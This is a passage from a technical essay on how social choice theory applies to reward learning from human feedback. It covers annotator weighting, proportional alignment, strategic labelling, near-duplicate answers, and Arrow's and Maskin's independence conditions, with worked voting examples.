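Suppose voters 1 and 2, who rank red first, each label twice as many comparisons as each of the other three voters, spread evenly over the pairs. Labels comparing blue with red now favour red four to three, so blue's share falls from 3/5 to 3/7. Its share against green falls by the same amount. Blue is still the Condorcet winner if each voter counts equally, but it loses to both red and green if each label counts equally, and the majority ranking changes from blue, red, green to red, green, blue.

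We can test anonymity directly by having voters 1 and 5 trade ballots while voters 1 and 2 keep labelling twice as often as the others. Two people still rank red first and three rank blue first, but voter 1's double labels now favour blue, which beats red by four labels to three. The majority winner therefore depends on who holds which ranking, which violates anonymity.

The Borda ranking that standard training produces can change in the same way. Red ranks first when everyone labels equally often. If each of the three blue-first voters provides more than 4/3 as many labels as each of the other two voters, more than two-thirds of the labels comparing blue with red favor blue, and blue ranks first.

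Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, give a general account of these weights. They assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of an answer's features, and that the questions a model receives after release are distributed like those in training. The model they study chooses between two answers with the probabilities that the fitted rewards predict. They prove that pooled training gives each person the same average utility as a lottery that picks one of each question's labellers at random, in proportion to how many labels each gave, and follows that person's choice. In this lottery, someone who supplies 10% of the labels on every question has a 10% chance of deciding each one. The match holds for the averages but not for each question, as in the five-voter example, where the fit matched every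 answer's total but no individual contest.

The number of labels each person contributes can be very uneven. *Hotter and Colder* (2025) reports on 170 people who annotated the sentiment of Icelandic blog comments. They gave a mean of 113.7 annotations each but a median of 27.5, so the less active half supplied at most about 12% of the total. These are not preference data, and professional labelling contracts may spread the work more evenly, but if a volunteer project trained a reward model on such a pool, a few very active annotators would decide most questions.

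One fix is to divide the weight of each label by the number of labels its annotator gave. Everyone then has the same total weight, but not the same weight on each comparison. Someone who labelled only one comparison counts a hundred times as much on it as someone who labelled a hundred. A cleaner fix is to have everyone label the same comparisons, or at least the same number of them. *Whose Preferences?* (2024) describes a new round of data collection undertaken because the annotators in an earlier dataset had given unequal numbers of labels.

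Some developers deliberately depart from equal weights. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes filtering and weighting ordinary users' preferences by their estimated quality. *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025) adds two parameters for each annotator to the Bradley-Terry model, an offset and a slope, to correct for differences in how people use a numerical scale. Both methods violate anonymity, though the motive is sensible if some labels are careless. But when quality is measured by agreement with other people, a label that reflects an unusual value can be scored as careless.

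### Admission and representation

The anonymity axiom requires a rule to treat all annotators equally. It does not cover who can become an annotator or whether the annotators resemble the people the model affects, so a rule can satisfy the axiom and still give a skewed result.

Rules about which annotators to include can change results a great deal. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that removing annotators who answered inconsistently flipped the majority verdict on whether a response was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. It also moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. They found that inconsistency leans in a particular direction, whereas removing random noise would leave averages mostly unchanged. They argue that developers should establish whether a response expresses a preference before asking how to aggregate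 it. This is reasonable, because no voting rule can recover an opinion that someone never had. But a consistency filter also determines who gets a vote, and the people it excludes may have other things in common.

Making an annotator pool representative can conflict with treating annotators equally. Suppose 60% of the people whom a model affects rank red first and 40% rank blue first, while the pool contains the usual two red-first voters and three blue-first voters. To match the population, each red-first annotator must count 2.25 times as much as each blue-first annotator. Survey researchers routinely make corrections like this. Such weighting violates anonymity among the annotators so that the people they represent count more equally.

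*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) makes the composition of the pool an explicit choice. The system learns a small reward model for each person and selects some of these models for a jury, which votes on candidate answers each time someone uses the system. Freedman writes that the jury should represent the people whom a decision affects, but she leaves open how to measure that. Her prototype, which uses simulated annotators from several centuries, draws jurors at random with equal numbers from each period. This equal split is also a choice of weights, but anyone can inspect and dispute it. That is her main reason for preferring a jury to a single reward model trained on pooled labels.

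### Experts against crowdworkers

*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) measures how much the choice of pool matters when both pools judge the same answers. It uses MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons between answers from six language models. Two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each comparison on a five-point scale. Jha found that the two experts on a comparison disagreed 50.1% of the time, although MultiPref's creators had assumed that annotators within a group do not vary.

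Each pool had only two annotators, so a disagreement left no majority and the result depended on how the analyst broke the tie. Jha therefore based the main analysis on comparisons where the two annotators within each pool agreed with each other. A second dataset, MT-Bench, allowed a similar test comparing the benchmark's own authors with experts they had recruited.

| | MultiPref | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
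| Pools | Experts and crowdworkers | Benchmark authors and recruited experts |
| Comparisons where both pools agreed internally | 2,885 | 246 |
| The pools gave different labels, counting ties as a label | 23.6% | 30.5% |
| The pools named opposite winners | 9.2% | 8.5% |

Jha calls the 9.2% a floor, because comparisons on which both pools agree internally are probably the easier ones. Whether it is a floor depends on how one counts the other comparisons. If every split pool counts as a tie, the pools pick opposite winners in the same 265 or so comparisons as before, which is 2.5% of all 10,461. Under the tie-breaking rule that Jha used for the leaderboard, which favours whichever answer came first, the figure is 29.8%. The data therefore support the claim that experts and crowdworkers sometimes prefer opposite answers, but they do not establish how often.

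MultiPref also lacks a second pair of experts on each comparison to serve as a baseline. Without one, it is harder to tell whether expertise or ordinary variation between pairs of people explains the cases where two experts agree on one answer and two crowdworkers agree on the other. Since individual experts disagree half the time, ordinary variation could account for a good part of these reversals.

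Despite the reversals, the two pools ranked the six models identically on both datasets. Jha warns against relying much on this agreement. Switching pools typically moved a model's win rate by about 2 percentage points, and the gaps between models were mostly larger than that. When Jha resampled the comparisons, at least one model changed place in 28% of the trials. If the shifts stayed the same and the models were spaced evenly over the same range, the estimated chance of a change would be 86% with ten models and almost 100% with twenty.

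Jha conjectures that reversals that cancel out in a leaderboard may not cancel out in a reward model's scores, because the model learns from individual comparisons, but did not train a reward model to test this. The study tested three AI judges, which developers often use in place of human annotators. All three agreed with the crowd majority more often than with the expert majority, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. The question of which pool to follow therefore remains when a developer replaces human labels with AI labels.

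Few datasets allow this kind of check. Jha tried four and could use only two. PRISM assigns one participant to each conversation, so no two people judge the same item, and HelpSteer2 came with combined scores and no annotator identities. Jha recommends that developers keep each annotator's labels and report which pool produced them. Without those records, outsiders cannot test anonymity or work out how much weight each annotator had.

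### Answers in proportion to support

Equal weights do not guarantee a minority any influence on what a model produces. If 51% of annotators prefer one answer and 49% prefer another, a policy that maximises reward without a penalty always gives the first answer. Training on each annotator's label as a separate example does not prevent this. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports that reward models, even when trained this way, score two answers about as far apart when annotators disagree as when they agree.

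Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, turn the complaint into an axiom, population-proportional alignment. Let w_i be the share of people who rank answer i first, and π(i) the probability that the policy gives that answer. The axiom requires

$$\frac{\pi(i)}{w_i} \ge \alpha$$

for every answer that someone ranks first, where α is above zero and may depend on the profile. An α of 1 means exact proportionality. Random dictatorship, which picks a voter by lot and gives that voter's favourite, achieves it. For the five voters it would give blue 60% of the time and red 40%.

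Pairwise labels don't contain enough information to carry out this lottery. Suppose half the voters rank red, green, blue and the other half rank blue, green, red. In a second profile, half rank green, red, blue and the other half rank blue, red, green. Nobody's favourite is green in the first profile, and nobody's favourite is red in the second. But every pairwise contest is an even split in both, so a system given only the vote shares cannot tell the profiles apart.

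Kim and colleagues work with an upper limit instead. Everyone who ranks an answer first votes for it in all of its contests, so the number of such people cannot exceed the answer's worst result. Call this worst share u_i. Their rule gives each answer a probability proportional to it:

$$\pi(i) = \frac{u_i}{\sum_j u_j}$$

For the five voters, u is 0.6 for blue, 0.4 for red and 0 for green. These add up to 1, so the rule gives exactly the proportional result. When every contest is an even split, each u is 0.5 and each answer gets a third of the probability. An answer that half the voters rank first then receives two-thirds of its proportional share, and one that nobody ranks first also receives a third of the probability. Kim and colleagues prove that, with M answers, no method based on pairwise data can guarantee more than 2/M of the proportional share on every profile. With three answers,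 that limit is two-thirds.

The rule satisfies Pareto efficiency, but no proportional rule can satisfy Condorcet consistency as Kim and colleagues define it, because a policy must then give the Condorcet winner every time. They add a parameter that gradually moves the rule from proportional shares towards always giving the answer with the highest u, which is the Condorcet winner if there is one.

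In a test on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, standard RLHF recommended a film that people preferred to a random one 77.8% of the time, but it gave the supporters of at least one film nothing. The proportional version gave every film's supporters at least 49% of their proportional share, and people preferred its recommendations to a random film only 59.9% of the time. The gains were much smaller in a language model with three billion parameters. On artificial questions about favourite colours, the worst-served group received about 9% of its share, compared with zero under the standard method. On a dataset where GPT-4.1 supplied the preferences, the improvement was clear for one type of disagreement (50% compared with 38%) and slight for the other (14% compared with 13%).

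*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) keeps the disagreement in the reward itself by replacing the single reward model with a weighted ensemble. The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if, for every two answers, the weighted share of reward models that score one higher equals the share of annotators who prefer it. Two reward models suffice for the five voters: one with weight 0.4 that ranks red, green, blue, and one with weight 0.6 that ranks blue, red, green.

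A developer could always calibrate an ensemble by training a reward model for each annotator, but that would be expensive. Halpern and colleagues prove that the number of models needed depends on the acceptable error, not on the number of annotators. As in an opinion poll, the vote share among k randomly chosen annotators differs from the population's by an average squared error of at most 1/(4k), so 25 reward models are enough for an error of 0.01. Finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is computationally intractable in general, even for one prompt with known vote shares. In practice, Halpern and colleagues train the first reward model on the vote shares, train each later one on the remaining error, and readjust the weights after each step.

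With this method they fitted eight reward models to each of four datasets, one of which used scores from models in place of human votes. Two to four reward models were enough to match the vote shares on new prompts better than any single reward model that casts an all-or-nothing vote on each pair. Such a model is easy to beat, since in the five-voter profile the best one has an average squared error of 0.107, compared with 0.031 for the probabilities from the ordinary Bradley-Terry fit. The comparison is fair if policy training will push the model towards whichever answer scores higher anyway, but it does not show that the ensemble describes annotators better than a standard reward model's own probabilities do.

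The developer of a calibrated ensemble must still decide how to use it. The system can show the user several answers, let the user pick a reward model, or pick a reward model at random according to the weights. Random choice gives each view its share of the answers, including views that most people find repellent. That proportionality is easier to defend for story ideas than for medical advice. Halpern and colleagues prove that a developer can drop the reward models that disagree most with the population and lose only a limited amount of calibration. They also say that a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer on highly contested or sensitive subjects.

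### Strategic labelling

The Borda count is not strategyproof, meaning that voters can gain by misreporting their preferences. Suppose voter 3, who ranks blue, red, green, falsely labels green as better than red and answers the other two comparisons honestly. This one false label out of fifteen lowers red from 7 points to 6, which ties it with blue. In the idealised setting with β = 10 and equal starting probabilities, blue's probability under the trained policy rises from less than 5% to about 50%, even though the false label did not involve blue. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) describes the same tactic on public leaderboards that rank chatbots by users' votes, where a voter must first work out which anonymous chatbot is which.

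Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite showed in the 1970s that this problem extends far beyond Borda. Their theorem, known as the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, covers any rule that picks a single winner from every profile of strict rankings and allows at least three options to win. If such a rule is strategyproof, it is a dictatorship, meaning that one fixed voter always gets their favourite among the options that can win. Switching to the Copeland or Kemeny rule therefore cannot remove the incentive to misreport.

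Choosing by lottery can prevent strategic voting, which matters because a policy is a lottery over answers. Random dictatorship picks a voter at random and chooses their favourite answer. It is strategyproof because a vote matters only if its voter is picked, and that voter does best by having named their true favourite. But it ignores compromises. Suppose five people each have a different favourite answer worth 1 to them and nothing to the others, and a sixth answer is worth 0.9 to everyone. Random dictatorship never picks the sixth answer and gives people 0.2 on average.

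In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) prove that with k labellers, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average utility in the worst case, however much data it has. They derive this from the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem by turning each training problem into an election. They also prove that labellers can manipulate two existing methods for learning from diverse labellers. In one of these methods, a single dishonest labeller can make the final policy almost arbitrarily bad.

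Their example for that method has two labellers and two answers. Each answer has two features, and each labeller cares about only one feature.

| | First feature | Second feature |
|---|---|---|
| Answer a | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Answer b | 0.75 | 0 |

Labeller 1 values the first feature and labeller 2 values the second. Answer a is worth 0.5 to each of them, so it averages 0.5. Answer b averages 0.375, so the method chooses a. If labeller 1 pretends to dislike the second feature as much as they like the first, a's reported value to them drops to 0, its average falls to 0.25, and the method chooses b. Labeller 1's true utility rises from 0.5 to 0.75, while labeller 2's falls from 0.5 to 0.

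Kleine Buening and colleagues propose to estimate each labeller's feature weights separately and take the median for each feature. A labeller can always move an average further by exaggerating, but a median doesn't change when a report already on one side of it becomes more extreme. They prove that the most anyone can gain by lying shrinks as each labeller supplies more comparisons, and that the policy approaches the best one as labellers and comparisons both increase.

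These guarantees depend on the strong assumptions that rewards are weighted sums of known features and that policies can set the average level of each feature independently of the others. The second assumption rarely holds for language, since a very thorough answer cannot also be very short. The median also approximates the average well only when people's weights are spread fairly evenly around it. If three of five labellers do not care about a feature, the median weight is zero, however strongly the other two care. Finally, developers cannot use the method on a dataset that does not record who gave each label.

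Wojtowicz and colleagues conclude that ordinary pooled training is strategyproof if labellers always choose the answer they prefer. This seems to contradict the discussion above because they judge a different output. Their model picks between two given answers with the fitted probabilities, and is not trained further to favour the highest reward. Suppose voter 3 values blue at 2, red at 1 and green at 0, and the model answers each of the three comparisons once. Voter 3 gets a total of 3.8 with honest labels and 3.6 with the false label about red and green. That false label brought blue level with red in the sharpened policy, but here it lowers voter 3's total because it makes the model choose green more often.

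Even in that setting, the result holds exactly only for labellers whose choices aren't random. Someone who prefers an answer but would honestly pick it only 70% of the time can gain by picking it every time. *The Alignment Game* (2025) also proves that honesty is the best strategy, in a model where two parties shape an AI system through repeated rounds of curation. That result, too, is specific to one process and one measure of what each party wants, so it does not carry over to a reward model followed by policy training.

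The proportional rule of Kim and colleagues limits manipulation but does not rule it out. A group that makes up a share w of the population cannot raise its favourite's probability above (1 + w)/2, so a 40% group can get at most 70%. The rule does better than this guarantee in the five-voter profile, where voter 3's false label raises green's worst result from 0 to 0.2 and so lowers blue's probability from 60% to 50%. In the film experiment, a group that misreported strategically gained 6.1 percentage points on average under standard RLHF and less than 0.1 under a moderately sharpened version of the proportional rule.

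The worst cases in these theorems may be uncommon. Wojtowicz and colleagues applied random dictatorship to human choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers, and it lost only a limited part of the best achievable welfare. Random dictatorship does badly when a few people care intensely about something and most others slightly prefer the opposite, but that pattern did not arise in their data. In the chatbot data, which came from 2,387 annotators, some people still fared worse than if the model had chosen at random, and this was true under random dictatorship, ordinary pooled training and a policy that maximised total utility.

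## Irrelevant alternatives and near-duplicate answers

A developer's choice of which answers annotators compare can decide which answer wins. In the five-voter example with green included, red's reward was 0.305 higher than blue's. Suppose the developer drops green, so that annotators compare only red and blue. No voter has changed their mind about either answer, but the Bradley-Terry fit now gives blue a reward 0.41 higher than red's, because blue wins 60% of the comparisons between them.

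Reward fitting fails both the deletion test, which drops an answer, and Arrow's independence condition. In the independence test, all three answers stay, and voters 1 and 2 move green from second place to last. Green then loses every comparison, so its reward falls as far as the penalty on large rewards allows. As that penalty shrinks, blue's lead over red approaches the same 0.41. The economist Eric Maskin connects the two tests in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* (2024). Because Arrow's framework has a fixed list of candidates, he represents a candidate who does not run as one whom every voter ranks last.

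### The one-fifth condition

The proof of the Borda theorem assumed that annotators compare all pairs equally often. In practice a language model usually generates the answers, and some come up more often than others. Halpern and colleagues state the theorem for this more general case. Let q_c be the share of answer c in the sample, and suppose that each comparison uses two independent draws. The Borda score of a becomes its average vote share against a random draw:

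$$B(a) = \sum_{c} q_c\, p_{ac}, \qquad p_{aa} = \tfrac12$$

The value of ½ means that an answer drawn against itself counts as a tie. Subtracting the scores of two answers gives

$$B(a) - B(b) = (q_a+q_b)\big(p_{ab}-\tfrac12\big) + \sum_{c\neq a,b} q_c\,\big(p_{ac}-p_{bc}\big)$$

The first term reflects the direct comparison between a and b, and the sum covers comparisons with the other answers. Red wins 40% of its comparisons with blue, so the first term is −0.1 times the combined share of red and blue, or −0.1(1 − q_green). Red wins 100% of its comparisons with green and blue wins 60%, so the sum is 0.4 q_green. The total is 0.5 q_green − 0.1, so red outranks blue exactly when green makes up more than one fifth of the sample.

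Equal sampling gives green a share of one third, which is why red came first. If green's share is 10% and red and blue have 45% each, with the same voters, rankings and loss, blue's reward is about 0.21 higher than red's. With β = 10 and equal starting probabilities, the optimal policy then outputs blue about 89% of the time, compared with less than 5% under equal sampling.

The choice of answers to compare is therefore part of the voting rule. It depends on which models generate the answers, how much randomness they use and which answers a filter removes. Unequal shares also violate neutrality, because the result depends on which answer has which share. A developer could make red win by sampling green more often, without changing any labels.

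### Why language models produce clones

Every voter in the example places green directly below red, so green could be a paraphrase of red that everyone likes slightly less. Nicolaus Tideman introduced a criterion for such cases in 1987, called independence of clones. Options are clones if no voter ranks any other option between them, so red and green are clones. A rule satisfies the criterion if adding or removing a clone never changes whether an option outside the set of clones wins, or whether some member of the set wins. Reward fitting fails it, because blue wins without green and loses with it.

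*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a group choosing a restaurant. A Chinese restaurant beats an Indian one with 52% of the vote. Then someone lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors as separate options, its supporters split 26% to 26%, and the Indian restaurant wins with 48% under plurality voting, which counts only first choices. Under the Borda count, a near-duplicate can instead help the original by giving it an opponent that it always beats.

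Chatbot answers often have clones. Halpern and colleagues explain that, for a given prompt, a language model concentrates most of its probability on a few kinds of answer. Each kind can appear in many wordings, orders and lengths. The number of versions that reach the annotators depends on sampling and filtering as much as on anyone's preferences. A developer can merge exact copies before training, but near-copies are harder to handle.

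Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, turn this concern into a requirement on reward learning. They represent each answer as a point in space, such as a text embedding, where distance measures dissimilarity. A method is robust to approximate clones if, for every set of answers and every tolerance δ > 0, there is a distance ε > 0 with the following property. Whenever someone adds a new answer within ε of an existing one:

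- the new answer and the existing one get rewards within δ of each other;
- the reward of every answer in the original set changes by at most δ.

The vote shares must match those of the whole population before and after the addition. Otherwise the reward might change only because there is more data. This criterion is stricter than Tideman's in one respect, since it requires all the rewards to stay nearly the same, not just the winner.

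Standard Bradley-Terry training fails the requirement even when the new answer is an exact copy. Procaccia and colleagues prove this with three groups of annotators, each following its own Bradley-Terry model. Across the whole population, a beats b with 64% of the vote, b beats c with 64%, and c beats a with 55%.

| Answer | Borda score with a, b and c | Borda score after adding a copy of c |
|---|---|---|
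| a | 1.59 | 2.04 |
| b | 1.50 | 2.14 |
| c | 1.41 | 1.91 |

The scores include a half point for each answer's tie with itself. Copying c moves b ahead of a, because b does well against c and a does not. A developer who looked only at c, the duplicated answer, would miss b's gain.

### The weighted loss

Procaccia and colleagues propose giving each answer a weight w that reflects how unusual it is. An answer's weight is the share of the space of possible answers that lies closer to it than to any other answer in the dataset. The weighted Bradley-Terry loss is

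$$\mathcal{L}_w(r) = -\sum_{a \neq b} w_a w_b\, p_{ab}\log\sigma(r_a-r_b) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_a w_a r_a^2$$

In an example from Procaccia and colleagues, the space is a unit square, and answers at three of its corners have weights 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. A new answer placed 0.1 away from the third corner gets a weight of 0.395 and leaves the original there with 0.025. The other two weights fall only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24. Because the new answer takes most of its weight from its near-copy, the rest of the loss changes little. They prove that training on this loss is robust to approximate clones.

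The proof assumes that annotators choose between answers with Bradley-Terry probabilities based on their own rewards, and that these rewards are Lipschitz continuous. That is, for some constant K, no annotator's rewards for two answers differ by more than K times the distance between the answers. Two very close answers must therefore split the vote almost evenly. The Lipschitz assumption fails if an embedding places two instructions close together when one of them contains an extra "not".

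The five-voter example also violates the assumption if green is a close paraphrase of red, because everyone prefers red to green, however slight the difference. The weighted loss ranks answers by their weighted Borda scores, so the weights play the same part as the sampling shares above. If a share p of annotators prefers red to green and the other vote shares stay as they were, red outranks blue when

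$$w_{\text{green}}\,\big(p - \tfrac12\big) > 0.1$$

Green cannot put red ahead when the vote between red and green is nearly even, as the theorem assumes. With equal weights of one third, green does put red ahead once more than 80% of annotators prefer red to green. The share could exceed 80% if annotators consistently favored the longer or tidier of two paraphrases.

The weighted loss does not always raise this threshold. Suppose the answers lie on a line from 0 to 1, with blue at 0, green at 0.9 and red at 1. Green's weight is then 0.5, and red ranks above blue once more than 70% of annotators prefer red to green. If red and green trade places, green's weight is 0.05 and blue always ranks first. The order of red and blue therefore depends on which of the two paraphrases is closer to blue.

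Procaccia and colleagues show that the weighted loss approximates the loss over all possible answers, with equal volumes of the space counting equally. This makes the weighting a deliberate choice instead of a result of which answers happened to be sampled. However, Halpern and colleagues point out that the weights depend on the embedding, the distance measure and the boundaries of the space. The theorem also does not give a single distance that counts as close enough, because ε can depend on the other answers in the dataset.

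In a test with the prompt "Describe Paris", GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers and simulated three types of annotator, who differed in how much they valued food, art and romance. With the standard loss, adding near-copies changed the highest-scoring topic from romance to art. With the weighted loss, the scores of all three topics stayed roughly the same. The test shows that near-copies can matter in a trained network, but Procaccia and colleagues constructed it for that purpose and say it does not indicate how common the problem is. They also suggest grouping similar answers before training, because real datasets often contain only one comparison for each answer.

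### Mishra's impossibility argument

By Arrow's theorem, replacing Bradley-Terry with another loss cannot restore independence of irrelevant alternatives if training still returns a ranking for every profile, satisfies Pareto efficiency and has no dictator. A rule can still avoid sensitivity to clones. The same 1987 paper by Tideman introduced ranked pairs, which locks in majority preferences from the largest margin to the smallest and skips any that would create a cycle. Apart from complications with ties, it satisfies independence of clones.

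Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, draws a more sweeping conclusion, that "universal AI alignment using RLHF is impossible". The first part of the argument applies Arrow's theorem to the annotators and concludes that no unique voting rule can train a model while respecting democratic norms. Two companies could hire annotators with identical preferences and still produce different models because they used different rules.

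The second part uses a theorem that Amartya Sen proved in 1970. Sen assumed that at least two people each have a private matter on which their own preference must prevail. He showed that no method can guarantee this for every combination of individual preferences and also respect unanimous preferences. In his example, a prude and a lewd man have one copy of a scandalous novel. The prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let the lewd man read it. The lewd man would most like the prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. The prude's right not to read it rules out the prude reading it, and the lewd man's right to read it rules out nobody reading it. That leaves the lewd man reading it, but both men would prefer the prude to read it.

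Mishra adapts the story to three statements about a political party: that it is fascist, that it is not, and that the matter is complicated. One annotator ranks them "complicated", "fascist", "not fascist", and the other ranks them "not fascist", "complicated", "fascist". As written, the example contains no conflict, because choosing "not fascist" respects both of the private preferences that Mishra protects and overrides no unanimous preference. Sen's theorem is still correct, so the question is what the two theorems imply.

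The Borda count treats all annotators alike but gives up independence of irrelevant alternatives, so Arrow's theorem does not show that a developer must treat annotators unequally. Reasonable voting rules can disagree without any of them being undemocratic. Dai and Fleisig also warn against reading the theorem as proof that direct public input is unworkable, because which axioms matter depends on the decision.

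Sen's theorem better fits Mishra's claim that one model cannot satisfy everyone's private preferences. Mishra's remedy is a family of models, each aligned with a particular group or task. This protects private choices but does not escape the theorem. If each man in Sen's story decides for himself, the lewd man reads the novel, although both would have preferred that the prude read it instead.

Mishra also recommends that developers publish their voting rules in model cards, the documents that describe a model's training and performance. This would be useful even if one rejects the impossibility argument, but naming the loss function would not be enough. The one-fifth condition shows that outsiders would also need to know how the developer sampled the answers.

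### Ways around Arrow's theorem

Real preferences may be similar enough to avoid the problem under majority voting, which satisfies independence and produces a ranking without cycles when an odd number of voters have single-peaked preferences. Single-peaked preferences are not enough for a reward model that follows the Borda count. In the five-voter profile, the Borda order of red and blue flips when voters 1 and 2 move green to last place, even though the preferences are single-peaked on the same line before and after the change. Borda does satisfy independence under some other restrictions, but the example Maskin notes is not one that anybody would expect annotators to meet. In it, every voter holds one of the three rankings in a Condorcet cycle, such as red, green, blue; green, blue, red; and blue, red, green.

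Another reply is to collect numerical utilities instead of rankings. Conitzer and colleagues suggest training a model to predict each person's ratings, then combining the predictions for a representative sample of people. But Peitler and Schlag (2024) show in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* that the impossibility persists when each person's utilities come from their choices between lotteries. Doubling all of one person's utilities leaves those choices unchanged, so the numbers don't show whose preference is stronger. Maskin adds that no known experiment can verify how strongly someone prefers one option, and that people have a reason to exaggerate even when there are only two options. They would gain nothing by exaggerating in a majority vote between the two.

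A third option is to choose a lottery over answers instead of a ranking, so that Arrow's social ordering condition no longer applies. Language models already answer at random to some extent, and Conitzer and colleagues argue that fairness may be a reason not to always give the same answer to a controversial question. The lottery must still come from a suitable rule, because the policy in standard RLHF is also a lottery, yet it inherits the effect of green from the reward model. A maximal lottery, which no other lottery beats in expected majority margin, is unaffected by exact clones, though Halpern and colleagues note that near-clones can still change it.

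The remaining approach is to weaken independence itself, which Conitzer and colleagues describe as the general lesson of the research that followed Arrow. A rule that uses only rankings and avoids giving a few voters special power must let the collective order of two options depend partly on preferences about other options.

### Maskin's modified independence

Maskin argues that independence is stronger than it needs to be to prevent spoilers, which is its main justification. In his example, 40% of voters rank Donald Trump first, John Kasich second and Marco Rubio third; 25% rank them Rubio, Kasich, Trump; and 35% rank them Kasich, Trump, Rubio. Trump wins under plurality voting, although 60% prefer Kasich to him, because Rubio takes first-place votes from Kasich. If Rubio's supporters moved him to last place, Kasich would win.

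Modified independence still prevents this but lets a rule use more of each ballot. If each voter orders a and b the same way in two profiles, with the same number of other options between them, then the collective order of a and b must also be the same in both. Rubio is never between Kasich and Trump, so moving him must not change their order. Plurality voting violates this condition because moving him does change it.

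Counting the options ranked between a and b is useful because they can indicate how strongly a voter prefers one to the other. Maskin proves that if an observer knows nothing that distinguishes the options in advance, the expected difference in utility between a and b is larger when the voter ranks a third option between them. For example, if a voter's utilities for three options are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, the expected gap is one half between first and third place and one quarter between neighbors.

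On this view, the Borda count treats the five voters correctly. Voters 1 and 2 each place red two ranks above blue, while the other three each place blue one rank above red, so red leads by four ranks to three. When voters 1 and 2 move green to the bottom, their preference for red over blue looks weaker, so blue wins. Green is also not a spoiler, because nobody ranks it first.

The argument fails if green is a paraphrase of red. Green's position between red and blue then shows only that it resembles red, which is no evidence that voters 1 and 2 care more about the choice than the others do. Maskin's assumption that the options are indistinguishable in advance may suit elections whose candidates are still unknown. It does not hold for a developer who can measure how similar the answers are, so the case for Borda is weakest where language models produce many near-duplicates.

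Maskin's main theorem is that a continuous rule defined on every profile satisfies anonymity, neutrality, modified independence, positive responsiveness and ranking consistency if and only if it is the Borda count. Continuity means, roughly, that small changes in the shares of voters cannot make the result jump past a tie. Positive responsiveness means that raising a relative to b on some ballots never lowers a relative to b in the result, and breaks a tie in a's favor if some of those voters switch from preferring b. Ranking consistency means that if the rule gives several separate groups the same strict ranking, the top option in that ranking also comes first when the groups are combined.

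A special case shows the idea behind the proof. Suppose voters can hold only the rankings abc, bca and cab, and a third of them hold each. The profile is symmetric, so anonymity and neutrality require a tie between a and b. Two-thirds of these voters rank a one place above b, and the rest rank b two places above a. Modified independence then requires a tie whenever two-thirds of voters prefer a to b, however they divide between abc and cab. By positive responsiveness, a beats b when more than two-thirds prefer it and loses when fewer do, which is the Borda result.

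The full theorem requires ranking consistency. *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions* (Gendler, 2024) constructs rules for three options that satisfy the other axioms, including modified independence, but differ from Borda. Maskin assumed infinitely many voters. *Borda rule and arrow's independence condition in finite societies* (Barokas and Nitzan, 2025) extends the result to finite populations with a new axiom that limits sensitivity to small changes in preferences.

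Holliday and Pacuit (2020) weaken independence differently in *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections*. They combine their version, Coherent IIA, with five other axioms and arrive at Split Cycle, a rule that follows majority preferences except for the weakest ones in each cycle. Split Cycle puts blue ahead of red in the five-voter example, so the two weakenings support opposite answers. Maskin's theorem also does not justify reward models trained on unequal samples of answers, because their implicit rule violates neutrality.

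### Letting the ranking depend on the menu

Peitler and Schlag argue that Arrow also assumed, without stating it as an axiom, that the ranking of two options does not depend on what else is available. They call this assumption menu independence, where the menu is the set of available options. An example from Sen shows why someone might reject it. A polite guest may leave the last apple in a bowl but take one if there are two, because taking the same apple is a different act when another remains.

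They also reject the condition that preferences about unavailable options must be ignored. Suppose that under one plan, four children each get 1,001 toys and a fifth child dies. Under a second plan, the four each get 1,000 toys and the fifth child recovers. Four of the five prefer the first plan, but their preferences about other outcomes, such as their own deaths, would show how little the extra toy matters to them.

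Peitler and Schlag keep rational collective preferences, Pareto efficiency and anonymity, and weaken one of the two restrictions at a time. If there are enough possible options, weakening either restriction leads to a single rule. Both rules rescale each person's utilities so that their worst option is worth 0 and their best is worth 1, then add up the results. Weakening menu independence gives the rule that uses each person's worst and best options on the menu. Weakening the other restriction gives the rule that uses their worst and best among all possible options, available or not.

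The menu-based rule responds to green differently from the Borda count. Suppose green is a close paraphrase of red. Voters 1 and 2 give red 1, green 0.95 and blue 0, while voters 3, 4 and 5 give blue 1, red 0.05 and green 0. Blue wins by 3 to 2.15 with green on the menu and by 3 to 2 without it, so the near-copy has almost no effect here. Now suppose voters 3, 4 and 5 find green far worse than red and give red 0.8. Red then wins by 4.4 to 3. If green is removed, red becomes their worst option and blue wins by 3 to 2, so a distinct third answer can reverse the result.

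For a language model, the scale depends on which answers count as on the menu, or as possible at all. One extremely bad answer can become the zero point on everyone's scale and shrink the differences between ordinary answers. Neither rule can work from pairwise labels alone, because a label records which answer an annotator prefers but not where the two answers fall between that person's worst and best.

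## When a reward model reverses a unanimous preference

When each answer's reward can be set independently, the Bradley-Terry fit ranks answers in the same order as the Borda count and never reverses a unanimous preference. Real reward models instead compute every reward from one shared set of parameters, which lets them score answers that nobody has judged. But changing the parameters to raise one answer's reward also changes other rewards, so training can end up giving an answer a higher reward than another that every voter prefers.

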